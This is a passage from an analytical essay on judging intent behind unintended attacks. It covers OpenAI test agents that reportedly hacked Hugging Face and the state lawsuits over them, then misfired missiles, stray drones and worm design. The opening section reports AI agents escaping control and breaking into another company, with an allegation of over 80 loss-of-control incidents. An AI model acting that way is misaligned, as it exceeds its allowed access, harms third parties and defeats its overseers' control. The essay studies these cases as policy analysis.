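Schneier also asked readers to imagine that the model had come from a Chinese company, which he thought would have caused an international crisis. Hugging Face's logs could have been identical, and the Chinese company could have given the same explanation as OpenAI, but Americans would have been much less willing to believe it. Delangue's quick acceptance of OpenAI's account therefore depended on trust as well as evidence, and OpenAI's prompt admission probably helped.

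State authorities have relied on consumer protection and business law, which do not require them to prove that OpenAI wanted a break-in. *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* (Kanchwala) reports that Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls and oversight had violated the state's consumer protection laws. On 30 September, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reported on a separate lawsuit, which argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

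California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to run models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed test environment without enough supervision. He also accuses the company of misleading the public and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. If California can prove that OpenAI knew of the danger, the company's conduct would come close to recklessness, even though nobody expected Hugging Face to be the victim.

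The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times but had made only 27 of those incidents public, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese report citing NBC News. Any incidents that OpenAI knew about before 7 July would strengthen the claim that it had been warned, while those it discovered afterwards would bear more on its openness than on its state of mind when it restarted the tests.

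*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the same day that OpenAI had replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI". California's claims remain allegations, and no criminal charges appear to have followed Hugging Face's report to law enforcement.

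## Missiles and air defences that struck unchosen targets

A homing missile has a much narrower range of possible targets than OpenAI's agents, which could have picked almost any organisation with computers on the internet. Somebody decides to fire the missile, usually at a particular object, and its sensor then steers it towards a radar echo or a source of heat. If it follows the wrong signal, it hits something nobody chose, and the victims have to work out whether the strike was deliberate.

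Homing or automated weapons hit a Russian airliner in 2001, two allied aircraft in 2003 and a Taiwanese fishing boat in 2016. None of these weapons could search a region, compare different kinds of target and select the best one to attack. The cases are therefore poor evidence of how often a weapon with an open choice of target would go wrong, though they are good evidence of how governments react to a strike that nobody wanted. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), counts a failure as an accident only if an autonomous weapon harms people its users did not mean to harm, or does so at an unintended time or place. All four strikes would meet that definition if it did not require the weapon to be autonomous.

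### Siberia Airlines Flight 1812

On 4 October 2001 a Tupolev Tu-154 was flying from Tel Aviv to Novosibirsk with 78 people on board, most of them Israelis. Ukrainian forces were firing missiles during an exercise in Crimea. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Tupolev Tu-154M RA-85693, Thursday 4 October 2001*, a missile from an S-200 air defence battery missed its target drone and homed in on the airliner. It exploded about 15 metres above the plane, which crashed into the Black Sea, killing everyone on board.

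People chose the drone as the target and decided to fire a long-range missile near an international air route, but the equipment determined which radar echo the missile followed. The S-200 uses semi-active radar guidance, according to CSIS's *S-200 (SA-5 Gammon)*. A radar on the ground illuminates the target, and the missile steers towards the reflection. The Jamestown Foundation's *Ukrainian Missile Downs Russian Jet* reports that the missile changed course because the drone returned a weaker signal than the airliner. The CIA's *Ukraine* (2001), an intelligence brief written six days after the crash, reports that Russian experts thought the radar had locked on to the wrong object. If the fault lay with the ground radar, its crew may have had a chance to notice it and stop guiding the missile. An error in the missile's own seeker would have been harder to detect from the ground.

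Ukraine's armed forces denied responsibility and gave inconsistent reasons. The defence ministry's press service said the missiles had a range of only 10 kilometres, and the navy said the exercise had begun after the crash. The head of air defence reported that 21 of the 23 missiles had hit their targets and the other two had self-destructed. President Leonid Kuchma, who had once run a Soviet missile factory, said an accidental hit was impossible.

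Outsiders already had good evidence against these claims. American officials said within hours that data from an early warning centre pointed to a surface-to-air missile. The Washington Post's *Evidence grows that missile shot down jet* (2001) reported that the S-200 was launched at 1:41 p.m. and the airliner vanished from radar at 1:44. Small, jagged holes in the recovered fuselage looked like shrapnel damage.

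The Irish Times' *Ukraine inches towards admission* reported that the head of Ukraine's security council conceded eight days after the crash that the cause "may have been an accidental hit". The defence minister apologised the next day, and Kuchma accepted the finding the day after that, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ukraine Leader Agrees Missile Probably Hit Jet*. On 24 October Kuchma apologised on television, let the minister resign and banned missile launches until the end of a safety review, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Ukraine Admits to Downing Russian Airliner* (2001).

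Flight 1812 went down three weeks after the attacks of 11 September, and Russian and Israeli officials at first feared terrorism. But neither government seems to have accused Ukraine of shooting down the plane on purpose. The exercise made an accident plausible, and Ukraine had no apparent reason to kill the Israelis on board. Israel did condemn Kuchma for saying that "bigger mistakes have been made", but it was objecting to his attitude. Hardly anyone doubted that the strike was unintended, and the argument was over whether it had happened at all, whereas investigators of NotPetya soon knew what had happened and argued about what the attackers had intended.

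The false denials are weak evidence about intent, because a ministry would have reason to lie whether it had caused an accident or ordered an attack. Some officials may also not have known the truth at first, just as OpenAI did not know that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The denials delayed any discussion of fault. Flight International reported that the investigating commission attributed the crash to "force majeure", a term for events outside anyone's control. A year later, the head of Ukraine's commission blamed a "tragic and fatal convergence of circumstances", according to RFE/RL (2002).

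Both descriptions are too generous. Ukrainian forces had chosen the weapon, the place and the time, and they had a warning 18 months earlier, when a training rocket hit an apartment building near Kyiv. The planners' best defence is that they could have thought the airliner was out of range, since CSIS lists a range of 200 kilometres for the type of missile that investigators identified, and The Washington Post put the plane about 240 kilometres away. But an American official gave the missile's range as about 250 kilometres, and with civilian aircraft nearby, a careful planner would have allowed a wide margin of error. The crew did not mean to hit the airliner, but whoever approved the exercise was at least negligent.

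Ukraine agreed in November 2003 to compensate the Israeli families and later made a similar agreement with Russia, at $200,000 for each of the 78 victims. The agreement with Israel stated that Ukraine was not legally responsible, but VOA's *Ukraine to Pay Compensation for Shooting Down Sibir Airliner* (2003) reported that the government had "admitted guilt".

Four Israeli families sued for $1.1 million each and lost on appeal in Kyiv in 2007. The court upheld a ruling that the investigators' findings did not support their conclusion, according to The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Court Decides Missile Not Behind Crash*. The government's lawyer argued that the metal balls in some victims' bodies were too varied to have come from an S-200 warhead. He also said nobody had found any part of the missile at the crash site, although investigators had announced in 2001 that the wreckage contained missile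 fragments. Ukraine was again denying in court that its missile had hit the plane, six years after its president had apologised.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) examines both cases.

On 24 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft, killing its crew. The battery was in a semi-autonomous mode that required a person to approve each shot. It misidentified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars and would have been a valid target. A separate system for recognising friendly aircraft also failed to identify the Tornado. The operator accepted the battery's classification and authorised the shot. An Army investigation later criticised Patriot crews for "trusting the system without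 question", a habit that researchers call automation bias.

The operator chose this target, since he approved an attack on that particular object, but he was wrong about what it was. In the case of Flight 1812, nobody in the S-200 crew had approved an attack on the airliner, even in the mistaken belief that it was something else. A human approval in a weapon's records is therefore good evidence that somebody wanted to destroy the object on the screen, but an investigator still has to find out what that person believed it was.

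The Army then kept its Patriots on standby to prevent automatic launches. On 2 April a battery's system showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator brought the system to "ready" to prepare for an engagement, but it was in auto-fire mode and fired an interceptor at once. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Investigators never established why it hit the aircraft, though its seeker may have picked it up after launch.

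In this case the operator had not knowingly ordered a launch. The machine targeted something that was not there, fired because of a setting the operator had forgotten or did not know about, and hit an aircraft that nobody had chosen as a target.

The victims' side had unusually good access to the evidence because it was fighting alongside the side that fired. Britain investigated the Tornado's loss as an accident and in 2004 published findings that attributed it to several causes, including the Patriot's rules for classifying missiles, its crews' training and a probable fault in the Tornado's own identification equipment. Neither Britain nor the US Navy had a plausible reason to suspect a deliberate attack. The day after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired at the battery and destroyed the radar without killing anyone. He had less time for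 such judgments and had to decide whether he was in danger, which did not depend on what the battery's crew intended.

The Army can be at fault even without hostile intent. The identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and an official task force said it was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed the problem. Patriot batteries had also repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. Commanders who knew this and deployed the batteries anyway were taking a recognised risk. Iraq's ballistic missiles gave them a serious reason to take it, so it is easier to fault the Army for not repairing a known defect than to call the commanders reckless.

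Two of the 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft, a rate of 18% that Army investigators called unacceptable. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so about one in 20,000 ended in such a loss. The low rate per sortie helps explain how a system could seem reliable in daily use and still kill friendly pilots within two weeks.

Scharre argues that although people contributed to the damage, they also limited it by noticing the errors and stopping the batteries from firing again. A fully autonomous version that nobody could interrupt could have kept firing at misidentified aircraft until it ran out of missiles. Morris and the operators of NotPetya had no way to stop their worms once they were spreading.

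### Taiwan's misfired anti-ship missile

On 1 July 2016 a Taiwanese patrol ship docked at the Tsoying naval base in southern Taiwan accidentally launched a Hsiung Feng III, a supersonic anti-ship missile. The navy said that a petty officer had left the firing system in combat mode instead of training mode during a drill. The operators could not recall the missile after launch. It flew about 75 kilometres over the Taiwan Strait and tore through the wheelhouse of a Taiwanese fishing boat without exploding, killing the captain and injuring three of his crew.

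No one had selected the fishing boat as a target. A Hsiung Feng III switches on its own radar near the end of its flight to search for a ship, and it apparently detected the boat. The missile was less constrained than the S-200 because it could search without a ground radar to illuminate a target. But it was still searching for a ship-sized echo in the area ahead of it and could not identify a fishing boat as civilian.

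The dead captain was Taiwanese, so the victims had little reason to suspect an attack, and prosecutors charged members of the ship's crew with negligence. Beijing had more reason for suspicion, because the missile had flown into the strait between China and Taiwan on the anniversary of the Chinese Communist Party's founding. A few weeks earlier, Taiwan had also inaugurated a president whom Beijing distrusted, and only days before the launch, Beijing had announced that its official channel of communication with Taipei was suspended.

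Zhang Zhijun, who headed China's Taiwan Affairs Office, demanded a responsible explanation and said the incident had caused a serious impact. He tied his complaint to Taipei's refusal to accept Beijing's terms for cross-strait relations. China did not publicly call the launch an attack or respond with force. It could wait for an explanation because the missile had hit a Taiwanese boat well short of the mainland. If it had hit a Chinese warship, Beijing would have found it much harder to accept the petty officer's error as an accident.

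### What the UN panel wrote about the Kargu-2

A Turkish drone called the Kargu-2 is often cited as the first weapon to have hunted people without human control. The claim comes from a March 2021 report by the UN Security Council's panel of experts on Libya. The panel wrote that, in 2020, drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down and remotely engaged retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. It added that the autonomous systems were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator.

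The report describes the Kargu-2's capabilities more clearly than its use. It does not identify an attack in which a Kargu-2 chose its target, or establish that one killed anybody while operating by itself. The phrase "remotely engaged" could even describe a person flying the drone by radio. The manufacturer, STM, said that an operator has to approve each attack. STM sells the weapon, so its account deserves some caution, but the panel published no flight records or control logs that would contradict it.

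Even on the strongest reading, the report would be evidence only that somebody used an autonomous weapon, not that the weapon hit the wrong target. The drones' operators wanted to attack Haftar's retreating fighters.

### Drones that strayed into NATO countries

Governments had to judge more unintended incursions in 2026, when Ukraine attacked Russian oil ports on the Baltic Sea and some of its drones ended up in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. In March, one hit the chimney of an Estonian power plant. Days later, two crashed near the Finnish town of Kouvola without injuring anyone. The Hans India's *Two drones crash in Finland after entering airspace* reports that Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, said they were probably Ukrainian drones that Russian interference had pushed off course. Police were still trying to find out where they had come from.

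Estonia had more evidence when a Romanian NATO jet shot down a drone over its territory on 19 May. Its forces had tracked the drone before it crossed the border from Russia. They also reported heavy jamming in the area, which drowns out satellite navigation signals, and GPS spoofing, which replaces them with false ones. Ukraine apologised for "such unintended incidents" and said Russia was redirecting its drones, according to Global News' *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone in Estonian airspace* (2026). Estonia identified the drone as Ukrainian but blamed Moscow, and said Ukraine had a right to strike military targets in Russia.

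People had picked the drones' destinations, and the navigation equipment failed to guide the drones there. Nothing in these reports suggests that the drones were selecting targets themselves. The drones that fell in Finnish forests hurt nobody, so in UNIDIR's terms they were failures but not accidents.

Russia's intentions are less clear than Ukraine's. If its forces jammed signals to protect the ports, stray drones were a side effect that they may have foreseen and accepted. If they fed drones false positions to send them into Estonia, they were using Ukraine's weapons to provoke a NATO country. Ukraine's word "redirect" suggests the second, but the published evidence fits either. Moscow instead says that Ukraine uses NATO airspace as cover for its attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *Latvia says NATO jets activated after brief airspace threat*. Ukraine, Estonia and Latvia all deny that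 Ukraine launches attacks from Baltic territory.

Estonia had judged a Russian incursion very differently in September 2025, when three Russian fighter jets spent 12 minutes in its airspace. The Independent's *Russian fighter jets enter Estonian airspace in ‘brazen’ incursion* reports that Estonia summoned a Russian diplomat and asked for consultations with its allies. Estonia's military said the jets had filed no flight plans, turned off their transponders and were not in radio contact with air traffic control.

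Those three signs would not distinguish an attack from an accident in the drone cases, because a drone sent to bomb a port doesn't file a flight plan or announce its position, even if it later strays off course. Estonia's different verdicts are easier to explain by who sent the aircraft and what else that country had been doing. The Russian jets had pilots who could see where they were and turn back, and Estonia had already counted three Russian violations that year. Ukraine's government was friendly, had an obvious target elsewhere, and apologised the same day.

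After the first few incidents, Ukraine knew that some drones launched towards the Baltic ports would probably end up in neighbouring countries, and it kept launching them, which made its apologies less persuasive. The government did not want drones over Estonia, but by the autumn it must have expected more of them. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reports that at least four entered Baltic airspace in one night in November. Whether accepting that risk was reckless depends on whether the strikes on Russia justified it. Estonia and Latvia have said that Ukraine is entitled to make those strikes, although the Latvian government resigned in May over its handling of the incursions.

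Officials have sometimes explained a drone's incursion before identifying its origin. In August Latvia's defence ministry announced that a drone shot down over Latvian territory had entered "as a result of Russian electromagnetic warfare", although the armed forces had not yet identified where it came from, Gulf News reported in *NATO jets shoot down drone over eastern Latvian airspace*. On 27 November another drone briefly crossed the Latvian border. The military sent up an interceptor drone, which returned without identifying the intruder's origin, according to Cole (2026), in *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*. Ukrainian attacks on the nearby Leningrad region that night made a stray the most likely explanation. But a night when Latvia was expecting Ukrainian strays would also be a good time for Russia to send a drone of its own.

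## What code and entry points reveal about intent

A drone that crosses a border and flies off again leaves almost nothing to examine, but a worm leaves copies of itself on its victims' machines. Kaminska and colleagues, three researchers at Leiden University, proposed a way to use those copies to judge whether the attackers tried to limit the damage. An investigator works through the attack in stages:

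1. *Entry.* Did the initial infection vector lead into one organisation's network or into thousands?
2. *Spread.* Which machines could the malware reach from there, and did anything hold it back?
3. *Payload.* Did the malware check where it was before it did any damage?

The payload reveals the most about intent. Kaminska and colleagues treat a worm's spread as a sign of carelessness when its payload also runs on whatever machine the worm finds. They do not treat spreading alone that way, because they accept that a worm may have to copy itself to reach its target.

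They applied the method to Stuxnet and NotPetya. The table gives their reading of those two and covers the same questions for the Morris worm and WannaCry.

| Worm | Entry | Spread | Payload | Did the design limit harm to bystanders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | An insider's USB drive, then five contractors, to get into one plant | Trusted networks and USB drives, probably meant only for the plant | Only on a very specific set of equipment | Yes |
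| NotPetya | An update to tax software used across Ukraine | Every machine within reach on connected networks | On every infected machine | No |
| Morris worm | One machine at MIT, with no particular victim in view | Any reachable computer of two types | None, since the copies themselves did the harm | Only through a faulty cap on copies per machine |
| WannaCry | Unknown | Local networks and random internet addresses | On any infected machine that could not reach a certain domain | No |

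The method clearly distinguishes Stuxnet from NotPetya, but mostly by their payloads. Kaminska and colleagues also use the payload to judge how far Stuxnet's designers wanted it to spread, so the spread stage adds no separate evidence. For NotPetya, they take the combination of stolen passwords and EternalBlue as proof that the attackers wanted the widest possible spread. They do not weigh its restriction to internal addresses, which suggests the attackers wanted a narrower spread. The method works poorly for the Morris worm, which had no payload to judge.

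In a 2020 U.S. Department of Justice indictment, prosecutors allege that Russian officers redirected the tax program's update traffic to their own server for a little over three hours, so that any customer's computer that requested an update in that time received NotPetya. They also allege that the officers looked up some customers' registration numbers to identify organisations that had downloaded a tampered update.

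Kaminska and colleagues read the collection of these numbers as a sign that the attackers wanted the malware to spread widely, but attackers choosing victims carefully would have collected them too. The indictment does not specify whether the look-ups came before the attack. If they did, some of the officers knew the names of organisations they were about to hit. No court has tested the allegation.

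### What it takes to aim a cyber weapon

Bellovin, Landau and Lin approached the problem from the designer's side. They call a cyber weapon targetable if it meets two conditions:

- Its users can direct it at explicitly designated targets.
- When they do, it keeps significant harm to everyone else to a minimum.

A 2016 draft of the second condition, which the security specialist Dave Aitel quotes in *A Peer Review of the Latest Bellovin Paper on Cyber Weapons* (2016), covered only harm that resulted from the weapon's effects on its intended targets. Read literally, that wording would have left out a bystander whose computer the worm infected directly.

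Even a precise weapon can fail the second condition, because computers depend on one another in ways an attacker may not see. Bellovin and his co-authors give the example of a foreign ministry's mail server that the health ministry also uses. A worm could check the server's serial number, damage that machine alone, and still cut off the health ministry's email. The check would show an investigator which machine the attackers meant to damage, but not whether they had tried to find out who else relied on it.

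*A Control Measure Framework to Limit Collateral Damage* (Raymond, Conti and colleagues, 2013) surveys malware from 1982 onwards and collects the limits that programmers built into it. The Melissa virus of 1999 sent itself to only 50 entries in a victim's address book. The first version of Conficker, a worm from 2008, avoided computers with a Ukrainian keyboard layout or internet address. These are passive controls, which a program applies by itself after examining its surroundings. Active controls need a decision from someone outside the program. For example, the operators of Flame, malware discovered in 2012, could send it a module that wiped it from an infected machine.

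For future weapons, Raymond and colleagues match each unwanted effect with controls that might prevent it:

- *Infecting the wrong machine.* Do not let the program copy itself, and enter only through targeted emails or machines already under the attackers' control.
- *Damaging the wrong machine.* Let only a person trigger the payload, or tie it to a configuration known from detailed reconnaissance.
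- *Exposing the weapon or its makers.* Encrypt the code, protect it against tampering, and have the payload delete itself from memory.

A ban on self-copying would rule out worms altogether. Less obviously, the advice about exposure conflicts with Raymond and colleagues' hope that outsiders will examine malware to verify that its designers behaved properly, because it tells designers how to prevent that examination.

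Gauss, a spying program from 2012, is an example of this conflict. Its makers tied the payload's encryption to the target computer's settings, so it could open only on a matching machine, which is about as strict as a target check can be. Outsiders could tell from this that Gauss had a narrow target. But nobody had decrypted the payload when Raymond and colleagues wrote, so outsiders didn't know who the target was or what the payload would do.

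### What a target check is worth as evidence

Suppose investigators want to know how an attack's operators regarded damage to bystanders. Imagine 1,000 similar attacks. In 300, the operators tried to confine the damage to their target. In 500 they were reckless about bystanders, and in 200 they wanted to harm bystanders too. Suppose also that a narrow target check would appear in 80% of the attacks whose operators tried to confine the damage, 5% of the reckless ones and 2% of those meant to harm bystanders. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

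| Operators' attitude to bystander damage | All attacks | With a narrow check | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to confine it | 300 | 240 | 60 |
| Reckless about it | 500 | 25 | 475 |
| Wanted it | 200 | 4 | 196 |
| Total | 1,000 | 269 | 731 |

If the investigators find a narrow check, the attack is one of 269 with such a check, and the operators tried to confine the damage in 240 of those. This raises the probability of limited intent from 30% to 89%. If the investigators find no check, the probability falls to 8%.

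The missing check hardly helps distinguish recklessness from purpose. The odds of recklessness over purpose started at 500 to 200, or 2.5 to 1. Reckless operators leave out the check 95% of the time, and operators who want wider harm leave it out 98% of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of these two rates, which gives 2.5 × 0.95/0.98, or about 2.4 to 1.

To tell recklessness from purpose, the investigators need a feature that is much more common among one kind of operator than the other. NotPetya's restriction to internal addresses might be one. Suppose 60% of reckless operators would restrict a worm this way, but only 20% of operators who wanted damage abroad would. If this choice is otherwise independent of the missing check, the odds of recklessness rise to about 7 to 1.

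That result depends on the two percentages. Someone who thinks Russia wanted to punish companies for doing business in Ukraine would expect the restriction about equally often whether or not the wider spread was intended, so their odds would stay near 2.4 to 1. The calculation is useful mainly because it makes people state such assumptions.

### Secrecy, bugs and borrowed parts

The 89% includes every operator who tried to confine the damage, whatever their reason. Richard Clarke, a former US counterterrorism chief quoted by Kaminska and colleagues, said Stuxnet felt as if "a team of Washington lawyers" had written it or governed its design. But its target check might also have been meant to keep the operation secret, since broken machinery in other countries would have attracted attention. Aitel writes that complex automated decisions about targets are central to a modern hacking toolkit,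 "if for no other reason than for covertness".

A narrow check, like Morris's limit on copies, is therefore poor evidence that the operators cared about bystanders. Operators who included it to stay hidden might leave it out once they no longer needed to hide, for example on the first day of a war.

Bugs can make a program's behaviour a poor guide to what its designers intended. Raymond and colleagues write that Stuxnet's limits on its spread through USB drives did not work, though they do not describe the fault. If they are right, anyone who judged the worm only by how far it spread would underestimate how much its designers had tried to contain it.

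A missing safeguard is weaker evidence of intent if the operators released the program early. WannaCry probably came out before it was ready, so its developers may have run out of time to add some parts. Releasing it in that state could still be reckless, but an investigator cannot assume that they chose to leave out each missing part.

Borrowed code complicates inferences about intent in a different way, because other people wrote it for other purposes. Kaminska and colleagues treat NotPetya's use of EternalBlue and Mimikatz, a freely available password-stealing tool, as evidence of how widely the attackers wanted it to spread. But attackers often use a powerful tool because it is available and works. Its presence shows that they were willing to use it, which is better evidence of recklessness than of a wish to cause worldwide damage.

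### Olympic Destroyer and the forged fingerprint

Attackers can also plant false clues. On 9 February 2018, shortly before the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, a worm that researchers called Olympic Destroyer knocked out Wi-Fi, display screens and the Games' website. It spread with stolen passwords, and its payload wiped files on shared network drives for an hour before disabling the infected computer.

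Within weeks, researchers and journalists had linked the worm to Chinese, Russian and North Korean hackers. Five days after the attack, Recorded Future had warned in *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) that such a mixture of similarities might be a deception.

The most convincing clue pointed to Lazarus, the North Korean group behind WannaCry. Programs built with Microsoft's standard tools usually contain a "Rich header", a hidden record of the tools used. *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, published on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, reports that the header in the worm's file-wiping component matched known Lazarus malware exactly and matched nothing else in the company's collection.

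Kaspersky's analysts then compared the header with the program itself. The header listed Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft toolkit from the 1990s, but the program contained startup code that only the 2010 version produces, according to a separate Securelist article. Somebody had copied the header from a Lazarus file. The attackers also seem to have made a mistake when they built another version of the component, without the one-hour delay, more than an hour and a half after the attack on the resort hotels had begun. They left its genuine header in place, probably because they were rushing to disable more computers before the ceremony and forgot the disguise.

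The attackers could add the false header easily, because the program ran the same way with or without it. A target check is harder to fake, because attackers who tie their payload to equipment they do not want to damage will spare their real target. Investigators should therefore give more weight to code that determines what a program damages than to names, dates and toolkits, which attackers can change without affecting the attack. A check that only excludes a few computers, like Conficker's test for a Ukrainian keyboard, is easy to plant and deserves less trust.

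Olympic Destroyer is also a hard case for the three-stage method. The attackers entered selectively, by sending malicious emails to the Games' partners and then moving through some networks by hand. At one ski resort, they released the worm from the server that controlled the lifts and gates, which Securelist considers a deliberate choice. But Securelist's analysis doesn't describe any check that restricted the payload to particular targets, and a computer name in one copy suggested that the worm had reached a machine in Austria connected with the European Union's tax information system. Olympic Destroyer belongs with NotPetya by the payload test, although its operators picked their main victims individually.

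The emails could have misled an investigator too. The attackers searched for addresses ending in sk.com and kt.com, which belong to two large South Korean companies. The search also matched krovy-sk.com, a Slovak timber firm, and bcel-kt.com, a finance company in Laos, so those companies received the emails. An investigator inside the timber firm would have had good reason to think the attackers had chosen it.

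The limited damage did not settle the motive either, because it would fit all the motives proposed. The attackers had administrator accounts and could have destroyed much more. Securelist suggested that they might have been demonstrating their abilities, testing a destructive worm cautiously or learning how to deceive researchers. American prosecutors later alleged that Russia was retaliating because its athletes were banned from competing under their own flag. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) accuses two officers of developing parts of both NotPetya and Olympic Destroyer.

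### Judging the design instead of the intent

Kaminska and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by proposing a norm that doesn't depend on intent. Under this non-binding norm, states should design cyber operations so that they do not inflict damage indiscriminately. A footnote adds that it makes no difference whether a state meant its operation to be indiscriminate, made a coding error, or failed to foresee how systems would interact. The norm fits awkwardly with the rest of the article, which repeatedly infers what the attackers intended, but it is easier to defend than some of those inferences.

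The norm's main advantage is that victims can apply it with the evidence they have. They did not need internal documents from Russian military intelligence to see that NotPetya ran its payload everywhere. *Remarks By Assistant Attorney General For National Security John C. Demers*, the 2020 announcement of the American charges, called the malware's worldwide spread "entirely foreseeable." Showing that the officers actually foresaw it would take evidence from inside their unit. The norm also gives states more reason to look for bugs before launch, because they have to answer for them.

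But a government still needs to know the intent behind an attack when it decides how to respond. A state that wanted to shut down foreign ports is more likely to try again than one that misjudged its own worm, and sanctions may do little to prevent a programming error. The norm also puts a state that spent months testing a target check and missed one fault in the same category as a state that never wrote a check.

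A precise attack can still be unacceptable. Kaminska and colleagues deliberately leave the legal distinction between military and civilian targets out of their norm. A worm that checked for one hospital's ventilators and damaged only those would comply with the norm, so states would need another rule to condemn the worm.

They also want states to review an operation's design before launching it. They object to ordinary legal reviews partly because software changes too often for lawyers to repeat the review after every edit, but their own proposal has the same problem. Between June 2009 and March 2010, Stuxnet's operators changed it to spread more aggressively, so a review of the earlier version would not have covered the one that travelled around the world.

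States have not even agreed to list increasing automation and autonomy in cyber operations as a concern. Two drafts of a United Nations report on cyber security listed it, and Brazil, Ecuador and the Netherlands supported including it. The final report of March 2021 required consensus, so the concern went into the chair's separate summary instead.

If governments adopted the norm, they could use it to decide whether a state had done wrong and use evidence of intent to decide how severely to respond. The amended Computer Fraud and Abuse Act already treats hackers roughly this way.

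## Where the comparison with autonomous weapons fails

A norm that judges cyber operations by their design could also cover drones if drones and worms are alike in the relevant ways. Those who think they are alike argue that in both cases a person decides in advance what to attack, and a machine applies that decision to targets nobody has reviewed. Stuxnet's operators did not approve each computer that the worm checked for centrifuge equipment, just as someone who tells a drone to attack any tank of a certain model does not approve each tank.

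Paul Scharre goes further than most and counts cyber systems as autonomous from the first worm onwards. According to Undark, he thinks autonomy is harder to grapple with in cyberspace than in physical weapons, and "also more urgent". Vignard writes that cyber systems and autonomous weapons belong together as subjects because computer code will make conventional weapons more autonomous. In 2017 she found that United Nations experts were discussing them in separate groups with almost no members in common. The weapons group spent much of its time on human control, which the cyber group had not discussed.

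### Crootof's objection

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* (2018) that comparisons like this mislead people. She examines how lawyers compare autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, soldiers, child soldiers and military animals. The first comparison understates how independently the weapons act. The other three overstate it, because a child or a dog always keeps some freedom of action, whereas a weapon's owner can rewrite its software or set it to require a person's approval for each attack. She concludes that states need new law for these weapons.

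Crootof also thinks analogies limit what people can imagine. The phrase "driverless car" suggests an ordinary car without a driver, although such a vehicle doesn't need a steering wheel. Similarly, people who picture an autonomous weapon as a single robot may overlook that it could also be a network of sensors and drones, or a piece of malware.

She therefore does not object to discussing malware and drones together, but her criticism of the ordinary-weapon analogy also applies to most worms. She classifies a landmine as merely automated because it responds predictably to a preset trigger and selects nothing. Most worms are closer to a landmine than to a weapon that makes inferences from sensor data. Anyone who learned about drones only from worms would probably underestimate how much a drone can decide.

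The best reply comes from Crootof herself, who accepts that the right analogy can change with the question. A self-driving truck might count as a vehicle under speed limits, but as a driver or employee when a court decides who pays for a crash. Worms could likewise be a good guide to one question about drones but not to others.

People may pick whichever analogy suits their argument. Crootof describes campaigners who treat autonomous weapons as soldiers when arguing that they cannot obey the law of war, and as weapons when arguing that states can ban them. Their opponents also switch analogies. The best protection is to settle the question before choosing the analogy. If the question is how well outsiders can infer what an operator intended, some differences between worms and weapons make the inference harder and others make it easier.

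### Worms copy themselves, but munitions run out

Scharre acknowledges one large difference in a passage that Crootof quotes, writing that "drones and robotic systems cannot self-replicate" and comparing malware to viruses and bacteria. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, add that a physical weapon beyond anyone's control still needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance, limits that software does not have. They compare a single rogue weapon to an industrial accident and worry far more about software.

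The number of victims is weak evidence of what a worm's operator wanted, because the same release might infect ten computers or 100,000. The number of munitions launched is better evidence of an attacker's intent, since somebody had to choose it.

Suppose a drone hits the wrong target in 2% of its attacks. If an army sends 50 of them against tanks, it should expect about one to hit something else, such as a bus. If ten hit buses, bad luck is a poor explanation, because independent errors would produce at least ten wrong hits in only about one in 20 million such raids. This still does not prove that the army wanted to hit buses, because all 50 drones run the same software, and one flaw or false signal could cause all ten errors.

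The timing of the launches would help distinguish these explanations. An army that launches all 50 at once may learn about the buses too late. If it launches them over several weeks and keeps going after it sees the first few buses burn, it has at least accepted the harm. Ukraine's apologies for stray drones became less persuasive for the same reason.

Limited munitions make intent easier to infer over a whole campaign, but a single worm attack is easier to judge than a single missile strike. A worm applies the same rules to thousands of machines, so investigators can compare the ones it damaged with the ones it spared, while a missile that hits one fishing boat leaves no such pattern to study.

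### What victims can examine afterwards

The victims of a worm usually have complete copies of it, while the victims of a missile may have only fragments, like those lawyers were still disputing six years after Flight 1812 crashed. A weapon's logs could be much more useful, because they might record what the sensor detected, how the software classified it and what a person approved. But if the weapon destroys itself, the operator is likely to have any surviving logs. Victims will therefore find it harder to infer intent unless they recover the weapon intact or the operator shares the logs.

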